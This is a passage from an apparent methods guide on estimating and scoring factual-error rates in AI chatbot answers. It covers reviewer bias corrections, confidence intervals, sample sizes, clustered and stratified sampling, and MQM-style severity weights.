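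The errors that survive checking also tend to be small. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from European guidelines on heart disease. Experts re-checked 100 of the 14,274 claims that an automated judge had passed. Five were wrong, but none was invented. Two answers gave the threshold for a type of rapid heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another excluded 130 from a blood pressure target range that should have included it, and another overstated the strength of a recommendation. A person skimming the guideline could easily miss any of these errors, because the claim and the source use nearly the same words.

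Tiredness probably makes this worse. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as a session goes on, and a reviewer looking for a few bad claims among hundreds has a similar job. It is unclear how strong the effect is for this kind of reading, but shuffling the items is a simple precaution. Otherwise one system's answers may all come at the end of the day, and that system will appear to make fewer errors.

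A reviewer who sees a machine's verdict first may adopt it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers check claims using either a search engine or a language model that judged the claim and explained why. When the model's explanation was wrong, the workers relied on it too much. Si and colleagues concluded that such explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the retrieved passages, especially where mistakes are costly. The study used models from 2023. Newer models are wrong less often, but their wrong explanations may be more convincing, so the problem may not have shrunk.

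Relying too much on a program's verdict wastes the reviewer's check. Suppose the program misses 20% of errors and a reviewer working alone misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 6% of errors get past both, but if the reviewer always accepts the program's verdict, 20% do. The more careful audits of 2026 therefore keep the two checks separate. Amatya and colleagues hid the automatic labels from their annotators, and the cardiology experts also worked blind. To save time, a team can show reviewers the program's verdict after they have recorded their own, and keep both.

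### How imperfect reviewing biases an error rate

Reviewers make two kinds of mistake, and these push the measured error rate in opposite directions. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that reviewers catch. Specificity is the share of correct items that they pass. Low sensitivity makes the error rate look too low, and low specificity makes it look too high:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

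The first part counts the errors that reviewers catch and the second counts their false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers flag 8% of claims as errors, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. The estimated true error rate is (0.08 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.68, or 8.8%.

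The correction looks small, but only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Out of 1,000 claims, about 88 are wrong. Reviewers catch 62 of those, miss 26 and flag 18 correct claims by mistake, which makes 80 flags. The reported rate is nearly right, while the list of errors is wrong in 44 places. At other error rates the same reviewers would be much further out:

| True error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Observed rate |
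|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 8.8% | 62 | 18 | 8.0% |
| 30% | 210 | 14 | 22.4% |

These reviewers would make a very good system's error rate look almost three times as high as it is, and a poor system's look lower than it is. The poor system's true error rate is 30 times the good one's, but it would appear only about eight times as high. As systems improve, false alarms become the main problem, so reviewers' specificity matters more than their sensitivity.

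The corrected rate depends on how accurately sensitivity and specificity are measured. Suppose the 0.70 sensitivity comes from a test in which reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.81, which gives a corrected rate between 7.6% and 11.1%. Small errors in specificity matter even more. If specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.98, the estimate would drop from 8.8% to 6.1%. That two-point difference is hard to detect without testing reviewers on several hundred correct claims, so a team that plants only errors can't use the formula with much confidence.

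The formula can also give a negative error rate, which is impossible. In the example, it would return −1.5% if the reviewers had flagged only 1% of claims. This happens when reviewers flag fewer claims than their false alarms alone should have produced, either by chance or because the assumed specificity was too low. The team should then recheck the specificity rather than report an error rate of zero.

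A more direct method is to have experts re-check a random sample of the flagged claims and another of the passed ones. In the example, they would find that 77% of the flagged claims and 2.9% of the passed ones were wrong. Weighting these figures by the shares of claims flagged and passed again gives the true error rate, 0.08 × 0.77 + 0.92 × 0.029 = 8.8%. This method uses real errors instead of planted ones, but it assumes the experts are always right.

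The cardiology study used the second half of this method. Five of the 100 re-checked claims were wrong, but this 5% rate was too high an estimate for all passed claims because the sample deliberately included extra claims on which a second automated judge disagreed with the first, and these were wrong far more often. After weighting the disputed and undisputed claims by their true numbers, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of passed claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That interval corresponds to between 95 and 963 undetected errors among all 14,274 passed claims. The share of all errors that the judge missed is a different figure, and calculating it would also require knowing how many errors the judge caught.

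### How long checking takes

Reported times range from about a minute to several hours per answer:

| Study | What the reviewer did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Compared a short conversational answer with one given passage | 73 seconds, after practice |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Compared a summary with a whole news article | 264 seconds, after practice |
| Liu and colleagues | Rated an answer, then compared each sentence with the web pages it cited | About 4 minutes |
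| Zhan and colleagues | Checked a program's analysis of one research-agent run, about 440 small items | 75 to 150 minutes |
| EBU and BBC | Assessed a chatbot's answer about the news | Up to several hours |

Checking times vary mostly because some reviewers have to look for more than others. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators were given the right passage, and they took longer when the source was longer. The journalists had to judge whether each answer was accurate, gave enough context and was supported by its sources, so they often had to go beyond the cited pages. Bad citations slowed them down further, because reviewers who don't find the claim on the linked page have to look for evidence elsewhere. Systems with more bad citations therefore need more checking and also take longer to check.

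Zhan and colleagues derive their figure from a total of 25 to 50 hours for one person to go through all 20 runs, or about 8,800 items at 10 to 20 seconds each. Ten seconds is too short to read a web page, but the annotators had already read the whole record and were mostly checking a program's work against it. Their pace is therefore a poor guide for anyone who has to open a new source for every claim.

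At four minutes per answer, checking the roughly 5,500 answers from the four search engines Liu and colleagues tested would take more than 360 hours. They paid reviewers $1.00 for each answer with citations and $0.38 for each one without, or less than $5,500 to have every answer checked once. At two hours per answer, checking the same number would take 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person.

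How a team pays its reviewers may affect what they find. The rate of $1.00 an answer was meant to equal about $15 an hour, but a reviewer who spends two minutes on an answer instead of four earns twice as much per hour. Rashkin and colleagues, whose annotators were full-time employees, warn that crowdsourcing sites reward speed when the task requires close reading. But speed isn't always a bad sign, since their annotators almost halved their time on conversational answers, from 137 seconds to 73, while the project lead's approval rate stayed at 97% or higher. A team can time a pilot of 20 or 30 answers before setting a budget or pay rate, and plant errors to see whether the fastest reviewers miss more.

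### A second reviewer or another claim

With a fixed budget, a team can have two people check each claim or have one person check more claims. If it only wants to estimate the error rate, checking more claims is usually better.

The reason is that verdicts vary for two reasons: some claims are faulty and others aren't, and reviewers are inconsistent. Kappa is roughly the share of the variation that comes from the claims themselves. A second reviewer halves the part that comes from inconsistency but does nothing about the rest, so the variance per claim falls from 1 to (1 + kappa) ÷ 2. Let r be the cost of getting one more claim ready for review, divided by the cost of one review. Comparing the two plans at equal cost shows that the second reviewer is the better buy only when

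r > 2 × kappa ÷ (1 − kappa)

Preparing a new claim would have to cost more than twice as much as reviewing it if kappa is 0.5, as in Amatya and colleagues' audit, and more than eight times as much if kappa is 0.8. A chatbot can produce another answer for almost nothing, so r, the ratio of preparation cost to review cost, is normally well below 1. It can be high when each claim requires buying a report or visiting an archive.

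This calculation covers only random inconsistency. If both reviewers are lenient in the same way, adding a second verdict or more claims won't correct the bias. The team has to measure the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity instead, which requires some double-checking. Liu and colleagues made a good compromise by assigning one reviewer to most answers and three to a random 250, which was enough to measure agreement with little extra work.

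A second reviewer is more useful when the verdict on a particular answer matters, as with a leaflet for patients. If each reviewer catches 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, two reviewers catch 91%. In practice the gain will be smaller because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, and smaller still if the second reviewer can see what the first one decided.

Double-checking flagged claims is also worthwhile when errors are rare. Suppose the reviewers from the earlier example check 10,000 claims, of which 1% are wrong. They flag 268, including 198 false alarms, so the observed error rate is about 2.7%. Checking another 268 claims would barely change that rate. By re-checking the 268 flagged claims instead, an expert could remove nearly all the false alarms and bring the rate down to about 0.7%. This is below the true rate of 1% because the reviewers also passed 30 wrong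 claims. In practice, the only way to estimate the number of missed errors is to re-check a random sample of the claims the reviewers passed.

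## Estimating an error rate from a random sample

Suppose the town of Eastmere runs a chatbot for its residents, and reviewers find that 12 of 200 claims from its answers lack full support. The town would like to know how often the chatbot goes wrong in general, including in the thousands of answers that nobody checked. The 12 errors can tell it, within a margin, if chance alone decided which claims the reviewers saw. (The calculations below treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct. A team that has measured its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity can apply the correction from the previous section afterwards.)

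### Choosing the population

Before drawing a sample, the team has to decide which answers the error rate should describe. "The chatbot's answers" could mean last month's or last year's, in English only or in every language, with or without answers to staff's test questions. The sample has to come from a complete list of those answers, usually the chatbot's log. If the log leaves out conversations that users deleted, the result doesn't cover them, and people may well delete conversations about health or money more often than ones about bus times.

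The team also has to decide whether a popular question counts once or every time someone asks it. Say 20 common questions make up 60% of the traffic, and the chatbot gets 2% of those answers wrong. Thousands of rarer questions make up the other 40%, and the chatbot gets 10% of those wrong. The error rate is then 5.2% of the answers people receive (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%), but close to 10% of distinct questions. Drawing entries at random from the log estimates the 5.2% figure, because a popular question has many entries.

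Pinterest, the image-sharing site, faced the same choice when it measured how much of its content breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) counts views instead of items, because one post may get many views and another none. That makes sense for measuring harm to users, but an editor who has to correct the faulty answers one by one might prefer a rate per distinct question.

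### Samples that chance did not choose

The answers users complain about are the easiest to collect but give a badly distorted error rate. If 5,000 of 100,000 answers are wrong, and users complain about 4% of the wrong answers and 0.2% of the right ones, the team receives 200 justified complaints and 190 mistaken ones. That means 51% of the answers users complain about are wrong, while the true error rate is 5%. The number of complaints may also double if the company makes the complaint button bigger, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

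The team could undo the distortion if it knew the two selection probabilities. Each justified complaint would stand for 25 wrong answers (1 ÷ 0.04) and each mistaken one for 500 right answers, which recovers the 5,000 and the 95,000. But to learn that users report 4% of wrong answers, the team must first know how many wrong answers there are, and that requires a random sample. Complaints also miss errors that users don't notice, such as a fabricated reference that looks fine. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to forbidden content.

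Two OpenAI reports illustrate the difference. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which an automated judge assessed answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. In the accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, and 4.8% of its answers contained a major error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. These conversations are useful for finding difficult questions and seeing whether a new model does better on them, but OpenAI expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in ordinary use and warns against reading them as everyday rates.

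The biases in convenience samples are less obvious. Questions that staff think up are probably clearer than residents' questions, and answers with free-to-read sources are quicker to check but may differ from the rest. A team that checks only answers in which the model had low confidence will usually overestimate the error rate and will miss the errors the model made with high confidence.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* about the labels that people attach to text for training AI systems. Programs that search for likely labelling mistakes help correct them, but a sample chosen that way can give a biased error rate. TACRED, a collection of labelled text, shows how large the bias can be. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), one team examined a small,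 biased selection of its labels and estimated that about 50% were wrong. Another team later checked every label and found that 23.9% were wrong.

### From a count to an interval

With a random sample, the estimate is simply the number of errors divided by the number of items, or 12 ÷ 200 = 6%. Most textbooks then add and subtract a margin:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of claims checked, and 1.96 is the value that gives 95% confidence. The result is 2.7% to 9.3%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that intervals calculated this way are unreliable, especially when errors are rare. If the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains that rate in 94.5% of samples of 591 items but in only 79.2% of samples of 592.

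One more item makes such a difference because about 15% of samples contain exactly one error. The interval for those samples ends just above 0.5% with 591 items and just below it with 592. The textbook formula also fails when reviewers find no errors, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids most of these problems. It takes each possible true rate in turn and keeps it if the observed count would not be surprising at that rate. With x for the number of errors and z for 1.96, the limits are:

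[x + z²/2 ± z × √(n × p × (1 − p) + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

For 12 errors in 200 claims, the interval is (13.92 ± 6.86) ÷ 203.84, or 3.5% to 10.2%. It extends further above the observed 6% than below it because samples vary more when the true rate is higher. Twelve errors would be much more likely at a true rate of 10% than at 2%, though both are four points from 6%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", is calculated directly from the probabilities of each error count. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 12 or more errors would occur in 2.5% of samples, and its upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer would. Here it runs from 3.1% to 10.2%. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is, but it is often wider than necessary.

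Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative", while Klie and colleagues prefer it because they would rather check a few items too many than too few. The Wilson interval seems the better default for a published error rate, since it barely differs from the exact interval at ordinary sample sizes. Its main weakness is at extremely low error rates, where its coverage can drop to about 84%. This happens because its lower limit is too high, which matters little to a team worried about how high the error rate could be.

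The choice of method matters more for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook approach with fewer than a few hundred items. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations of samples below 100 and warns against another popular method, the bootstrap. This method estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the sample. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

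### When reviewers find no errors

A sample with no errors limits how common errors can be, though it doesn't prove that the system makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent claims is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a team that finds no errors in 300 claims can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

For any reasonably large sample, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It works because (1 − p)ⁿ is nearly e^(−np) when p is small, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. Finding no errors in 100 claims gives a limit of 3%, and finding none in 3,000 gives 0.1%. *GhostCite* reports no errors in a check of 400 references, so the limit is 3 ÷ 400, the 0.75% given earlier.

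This is a one-sided limit, so the whole 5% risk of being wrong is the risk that the true rate is above it. The exact interval described above allows only 2.5% for that risk, so its upper limit for 300 claims with no errors is 1.2%. Either is fine if the team says which it used. If the reviewers had found one error in the 300, the one-sided limit would have risen from 1% to about 1.6%. A team therefore shouldn't plan on finding no errors unless it expects a true rate well below the limit it hopes to show.

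### How many claims to check

To choose a sample size, the team can set the margin in the textbook formula to the value it wants and solve for n. If E is the margin, then E = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), which gives:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

The textbook formula is good enough for planning, although the Wilson interval is better for the final result. The team has to guess the error rate p in advance, perhaps from a pilot. If the guess is too low, the margin of error will be wider than planned.

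| Expected error rate | Claims needed for ±1 point | For ±2 points | For ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,825 | 457 | 203 |
| 10% | 3,458 | 865 | 385 |
| 20% | 6,147 | 1,537 | 683 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many claims, because E is squared in the formula. The margin needed also depends on the error rate, since two percentage points either way is precise for a rate of 20% but imprecise for one of 3%.

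The number of claims to check hardly depends on the size of the population unless the population is small. Estimates vary because each random sample contains different claims, and the amount of variation depends mainly on the sample size. Population size matters only because reviewers don't check the same claim twice, so a sample that covers much of the population leaves less unknown. If a very large population requires n claims, a population of N claims requires n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) ÷ N). The 457 claims in the table become 314 for a population of 1,000 and 438 for one of 10,000, and stay at 457 for a million. Checking a fixed 5% of claims is therefore a poor rule, because it gives 50 claims out of 1,000, too few to be useful, and 50,000 out of a million, far more than most teams need.

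Few researchers calculate a sample size. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* surveyed 591 publications that introduced text datasets for training or testing AI systems. The publications contained 80 estimates of the share of wrong labels, 64 of them from checking only part of the data. None gave a reason, statistical or otherwise, for the number of items checked. Many used round numbers such as 100 or 200, and the median was 200.

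Klie and colleagues calculate that, for a batch of 1,000 labels with a true error rate of 5%, checking a random sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and checking 200 gives about 2.75. They recommend checking at least 500 items, or all of them if there are fewer.

A larger sample won't correct every bad estimate, however. The survey uses TACRED as a warning about small samples, because the team that created it checked 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, while a later check found 23.9%. But the Wilson interval for 6.7% of 300 is 4.4% to 10.1%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The two teams probably differed in what they counted as an error or how carefully they looked, and the first team would have got much the same answer from 3,000 items.

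Readers need the sample size too, because they can't work out an interval without it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% and back in about a day. OpenAI said most such tests have noise of a few percentage points, which is as large as the rate itself. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that the system card didn't give the number of test items. With 500 items, the interval around 4.2% would be 2.8% to 6.3%, and with 5,000 it would be 3.7% to 4.8%.

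### Claims from the same answer

The calculations so far assume that each claim is a separate draw. But a chatbot that misunderstands a question or finds the wrong page will often make several errors in one answer. Suppose reviewers check 50 answers with ten claims each and find this pattern:

| Errors in the answer | Number of answers | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
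| 5 | 3 | 15 |

There are 30 errors in 500 claims, so the error rate is 6%. Half of the errors come from three answers. If those three had not been drawn, the estimate would have been close to 3%, so this sample is much less informative than 500 separately drawn claims. Because the errors are clustered, only 28% of the answers contain any, compared with about 46% if errors were independent.

Statisticians measure clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if claims from the same answer are no more alike than claims from different answers, and 1 if the claims in each answer are always all right or all wrong. In this example, ρ is about 0.2 and the error rate is 6%, so once a reviewer finds one error, any other given claim in the same answer has about a 25% chance of being wrong.

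The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimate. Take an answer with m claims, each with variance v. If the claims were independent, the variance of their total would be m × v. With clustering, each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of claims adds another ρ × v, so the total becomes m × v × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]. The part in square brackets is the design effect:

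design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten claims per answer and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 500 claims are equivalent to about 500 ÷ 2.8 = 179 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a 6% error rate is 4.2% to 8.4% with 500 independent claims, but 3.4% to 10.5% with 179. A team that ignores clustering would publish the first interval, which is far too narrow.

A team can also estimate the uncertainty directly from the data, without calculating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For each answer, the team subtracts the expected number of errors from the number found and squares the result. It then adds up the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the total number of claims.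 At a rate of 6%, each ten-claim answer should have 0.6 errors, and the squares in the example add up to 80. The standard error is √80 ÷ 500, or 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 points if the claims were independent.

The effect can be larger in practice. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both kinds of standard error for the company's models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. That is a design effect of about nine, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a ρ of about 0.3. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. These figures come from scores on test questions, so a team checking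 claims in a chatbot's answers has to measure ρ for those claims itself.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative to Miller's method that uses one figure for how much the groups differ. It notes that Miller's method works better when some groups are much more uniform than others. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that even clustered standard errors can fail in small samples. With only 50 answers, three of which account for half the errors, the 1.8 points is itself a rough figure.

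**Answers or claims.** Clustering makes it better to check a few claims in many answers than every claim in a few. If a team checked one random claim in each of 500 answers, it would have 500 independent claims instead of the equivalent of 179. But reviewers would have to read 500 answers, so the best number of claims per answer depends on the cost:

best number of claims per answer = √[(time per answer ÷ time per claim) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

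Suppose it takes two minutes to read an answer and split it into claims, and one minute to check each claim. With a ρ of 0.2, the best number of claims to check per answer is √(2 × 4), or about three. In ten hours, a reviewer could check all ten claims in each of 50 answers, which gives as precise an estimate as 179 independent claims, or three claims in each of 120 answers, which gives as precise an estimate as 257.

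Checking only some of the claims in each sampled answer has two drawbacks. Reviewers have to give more weight to a claim from a long answer than to one from a short answer, because it represents more unchecked claims. They also can't tell how many answers are free of errors, so a team that wants the error rate per answer has to check every claim in each sampled answer.

Errors can also cluster across answers when they share a cause. If Eastmere's bus timetable goes offline for a week, every answer about buses that week may be wrong. This doesn't bias the estimate or make the interval too narrow if the team draws answers at random from the whole month. It becomes a problem if the team picks five days and checks 100 answers from each. Each day is then a cluster, and with only five clusters, the result depends heavily on whether one of those days fell in the bad week.

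Rewording questions to make a test set larger has the same effect. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who disclose mental health problems, reworded each item from two symptom questionnaires five times. The researchers averaged the results for each of the 42 symptoms and calculated standard errors from those averages instead of from all the responses. They call this choice conservative and say it probably overstates the uncertainty. But with groups of equal size, it gives almost the same standard error as Miller's method, so it is a good way to handle clustered data rather than an overly cautious one.

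### Oversampling a rare topic

A simple random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 answers that Eastmere's chatbot gave last month were about poisonous plants, where an error could put someone in hospital. A random sample of 600 answers would include about 12 of them. If two of those were wrong, the interval for the error rate on that topic would run from 5% to 45%.

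Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The team might draw 300 answers about plants and 300 about everything else:

| Topic | Answers last month | Answers checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous plants | 2,000 | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 300 | 12 | 4% |

The error rate for plants now has an interval of about 11% to 20%, which is precise enough to act on. But the team can't get the overall rate by adding up the errors. That would give 57 wrong answers out of 600, or 9.5%, because half of the sample is about a topic that makes up only 2% of the traffic. Instead, it has to weight each error rate by the topic's share of all answers:

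0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.2%

Another way to do this is to weight each answer by one divided by its chance of selection. An answer about plants had a 15% chance and stands for about 7 answers, while one of the others had a 0.3% chance and stands for about 327. The team can undo the distortion exactly because, unlike with the complaints, it set the chances of selection itself.

The drawback is a less precise overall rate. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 312, so for the overall rate the 600 answers are only slightly more useful than the 300 from the main group. If the team cared only about the overall rate, it would do better to sample each topic in proportion to its size.

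Dobi and colleagues apply the same idea to individual items. A program gives each item on Pinterest a risk score, and items with higher scores and more views are more likely to be selected. The researchers then divide by the selection probabilities to estimate the share of all views. The score affects only which items they check, not how they judge them, so a poor score widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. A fact-checking team could use a model's low confidence in the same way, but every answer still needs some chance of selection because weighting can't correct for confident answers that are never sampled.

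### Checking only what a program has flagged

Some teams run an automatic check on every answer and have people review only the ones it flags. As with Topaz's audit of medical references, this shows what share of the flagged answers contain errors but not how many errors the check missed.

Suppose a program flags 1,000 of 20,000 answers, and reviewers find that 90% of the flagged answers really are wrong. The other 19,000 could still contain very few errors or a great many:

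| Error rate among unflagged answers | Errors missed | Share of all errors that the program caught | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190 | 83% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1,900 | 32% | 14% |

The precision is 90% in both cases. To tell them apart, the team needs a random sample of the items that passed, as it does for errors that reviewers miss. Even 200 unflagged answers would usually be enough to distinguish 1% from 10%. The team can then treat the flagged and unflagged answers as two strata and weight them as before.

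In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied how often news articles quote odds from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. A language model picked out sentences that quoted odds, and two people independently checked 303 of its picks without seeing the model's labels. By the first person's verdicts, 98.7% of the picks were correct, with a Wilson interval from 96.7% to 99.5%. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that this estimates precision but not how many such sentences the model missed, because the sample contained only sentences it had picked.

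They separately tested whether their search step could find the right market for an article, but used only 21 hand-picked examples, which they had also used while developing that step. They therefore treat the result as a diagnostic, not an unbiased estimate. The two people agreed on 96.4% of the sentences, yet kappa was about zero, an example of the kappa paradox.

### When an estimate expires

The error rate for Eastmere's chatbot describes last month's answers. Applying it to this month's answers is a forecast, which will be wrong if the model, its instructions, the pages it searches or the residents' questions have changed.

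Changes in what people ask are easy to overlook because the chatbot itself stays the same. If a news story about a poisoned dog raises the share of plant questions from 2% to 10%, the overall error rate goes from 4.2% to 5.1% (0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 4%). A team that has kept separate error rates for each topic can make this adjustment from the traffic figures without checking more answers, but it has to assume that the new plant questions are about as hard as the old ones.

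A new model or a new set of instructions requires a new sample, and confirming a small improvement requires checking many answers. If the share of answers with an error falls from 6% to 3%, a team would need about 750 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would need fewer if it gave both versions the same questions, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Miller recommends this whenever possible. Using the same questions halves the number needed if the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5. But reusing last year's questions shows only how the model has changed, so the team also needs recent questions to estimate the current error rate.

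The method of measurement can change as well. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that its new safety scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier reports, because its policies, test sets and automated judges change over time. The safest comparison is to run the old and new systems through the same procedure in the same week. Similarly, when Pinterest updates the program that scores risk, Dobi and colleagues make the estimate with both the old and new scores and confirm that any difference is within the statistical uncertainty.

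How often to repeat the measurement depends on how quickly things change and how much each round costs. Pinterest uses an automated judge for most of the labelling, so it can produce a new estimate every day, and it alerts an employee when the rate shifts by more than a set amount in a week. Ibrahim and Zaki tested their findings from 2024 on data from 2025, but they caution that agreement between the two years doesn't guarantee the same result in 2026. A team that relies on human reviewers might draw a small sample every month and a larger one after each change of model. It should publish each error rate with the dates of the answers and the version of the model, so readers can tell when the estimate is out of date.

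## Turning recorded errors into a quality score

A quality score gives more weight to serious errors, whereas an error rate counts a wrong year in a reference and a wrong dose of medicine as one error each. Reviewers record the type of each error and grade the harm it could do. Each grade has a number of penalty points, called its severity weight, and a formula converts the total points into a score, usually out of 100.

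### How translators score errors

The translation industry has a detailed method for turning recorded errors into a quality score, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which dates from 2014. *CHORUS* (2026), a paper on a tool for professional translators, notes that MQM is still widely used. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current version. MQM suits sourced AI answers because reviewers check them as they check translations, by comparing a new text with an original. In MQM, "accuracy" means that a translation matches the original, not that its content is true, so it is close to what is called verifiability when checking AI answers.

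*From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) lists MQM's seven broad types of error: accuracy, terminology, linguistic conventions, style, local conventions, suitability for the audience, and design. Each has subtypes, and a team uses only the ones it needs. The reviewer then grades each error:

| Severity | Usual weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault |
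| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is |
| Major | 5 | Seriously affects the meaning or use of the text, or appears in a prominent place |
| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm |

A team can also give some types extra weight, for example by doubling the penalty for accuracy errors in a contract. The basic formula is:

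raw score = 100 − 100 × (total penalty points ÷ number of words)

Lommel and colleagues describe the result as the share of the text that is free of errors. That is true only if every error deducts one point and affects one word. With heavier weights, a score of 90 doesn't mean that 10% of the text is wrong.

The team also chooses a pass threshold. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, a client accepts ten minor errors or two major ones per 1,000 words, so a translation passes with a raw score of 99 or more. A client who needs legal translation might allow only five points per 1,000 words (a threshold of 99.5), while one who runs a technical help forum might allow 28 (97.2). In many systems, a text with a single critical error fails whatever its score.

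Because raw scores bunch up near 100, MQM now has a calibrated version that stretches the scale. Say a 5,000-word translation has 78 penalty points, or 15.6 per 1,000 words, which gives a raw score of 98.44. If the client accepts 20 points per 1,000 words and wants the pass mark to be 85, each point per 1,000 words lowers the calibrated score by 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The calibrated score is 100 − 15.6 × 0.75, or 88.3.

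Calibrated scores are easier to read but can mislead. They can be compared only on how well each text meets its own client's standard, though Slator, a trade publication, reports that they are comparable across different kinds of content. With a pass mark of 85, a score of 88 means four penalty points per 1,000 words for the legal client and about 22 for the help forum.

The current international standard, ISO 5060 (ISO, 2024), also uses error types and penalty points. ASTM's *New Practice for Analytic Evaluation of Translation Quality* was still a draft in October 2025. But MQM users don't all score the same way. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), MQM sets the vocabulary for errors and a file format, and everything else is a suggestion. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) gives a general penalty of 25 points for critical errors such as leaving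 text untranslated, while *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* gives 10.

### Scoring answers with sources

For sourced answers, the error types can be the ones reviewers already record: a fabricated reference, wrong details in a reference, partial support, no support, contradiction by the source, a missing citation and an unsuitable source. Severity needs a separate judgment, because the same type of error can be trivial or dangerous. For Eastmere's chatbot, the grades might look like this:

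| Severity | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | An obvious true statement, such as the one about evaporation from leaves, has no citation |
| Minor | A reference gives the wrong year, but the reader can still find the work |
| Major | The answer applies a finding about streets with mature trees to every planted street |
| Critical | The answer says a poisonous berry is safe to eat and cites a guide that says the opposite |

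Dividing the error total by the number of claims makes more sense than dividing by the number of words, because the reviewers judged claims. If one claim has two faults, such as a fabricated reference and a wrong number, the team can record both but count only the worse one, so that the score doesn't depend on how many labels a reviewer thinks to attach.

Suppose Eastmere tests two chatbots and reviewers check 200 claims from each. Chatbot A makes ten minor errors and two major ones. Chatbot B makes one critical error and no others. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, A has 10 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 20 penalty points and scores 100 − 100 × 20 ÷ 200 = 90. B has 25 points and scores 87.5. Other reasonable weights put B ahead:

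| Weights for minor, major and critical errors | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 25 | 90 | 87.5 | A |
| 1, 5, 10 | 90 | 95 | B |
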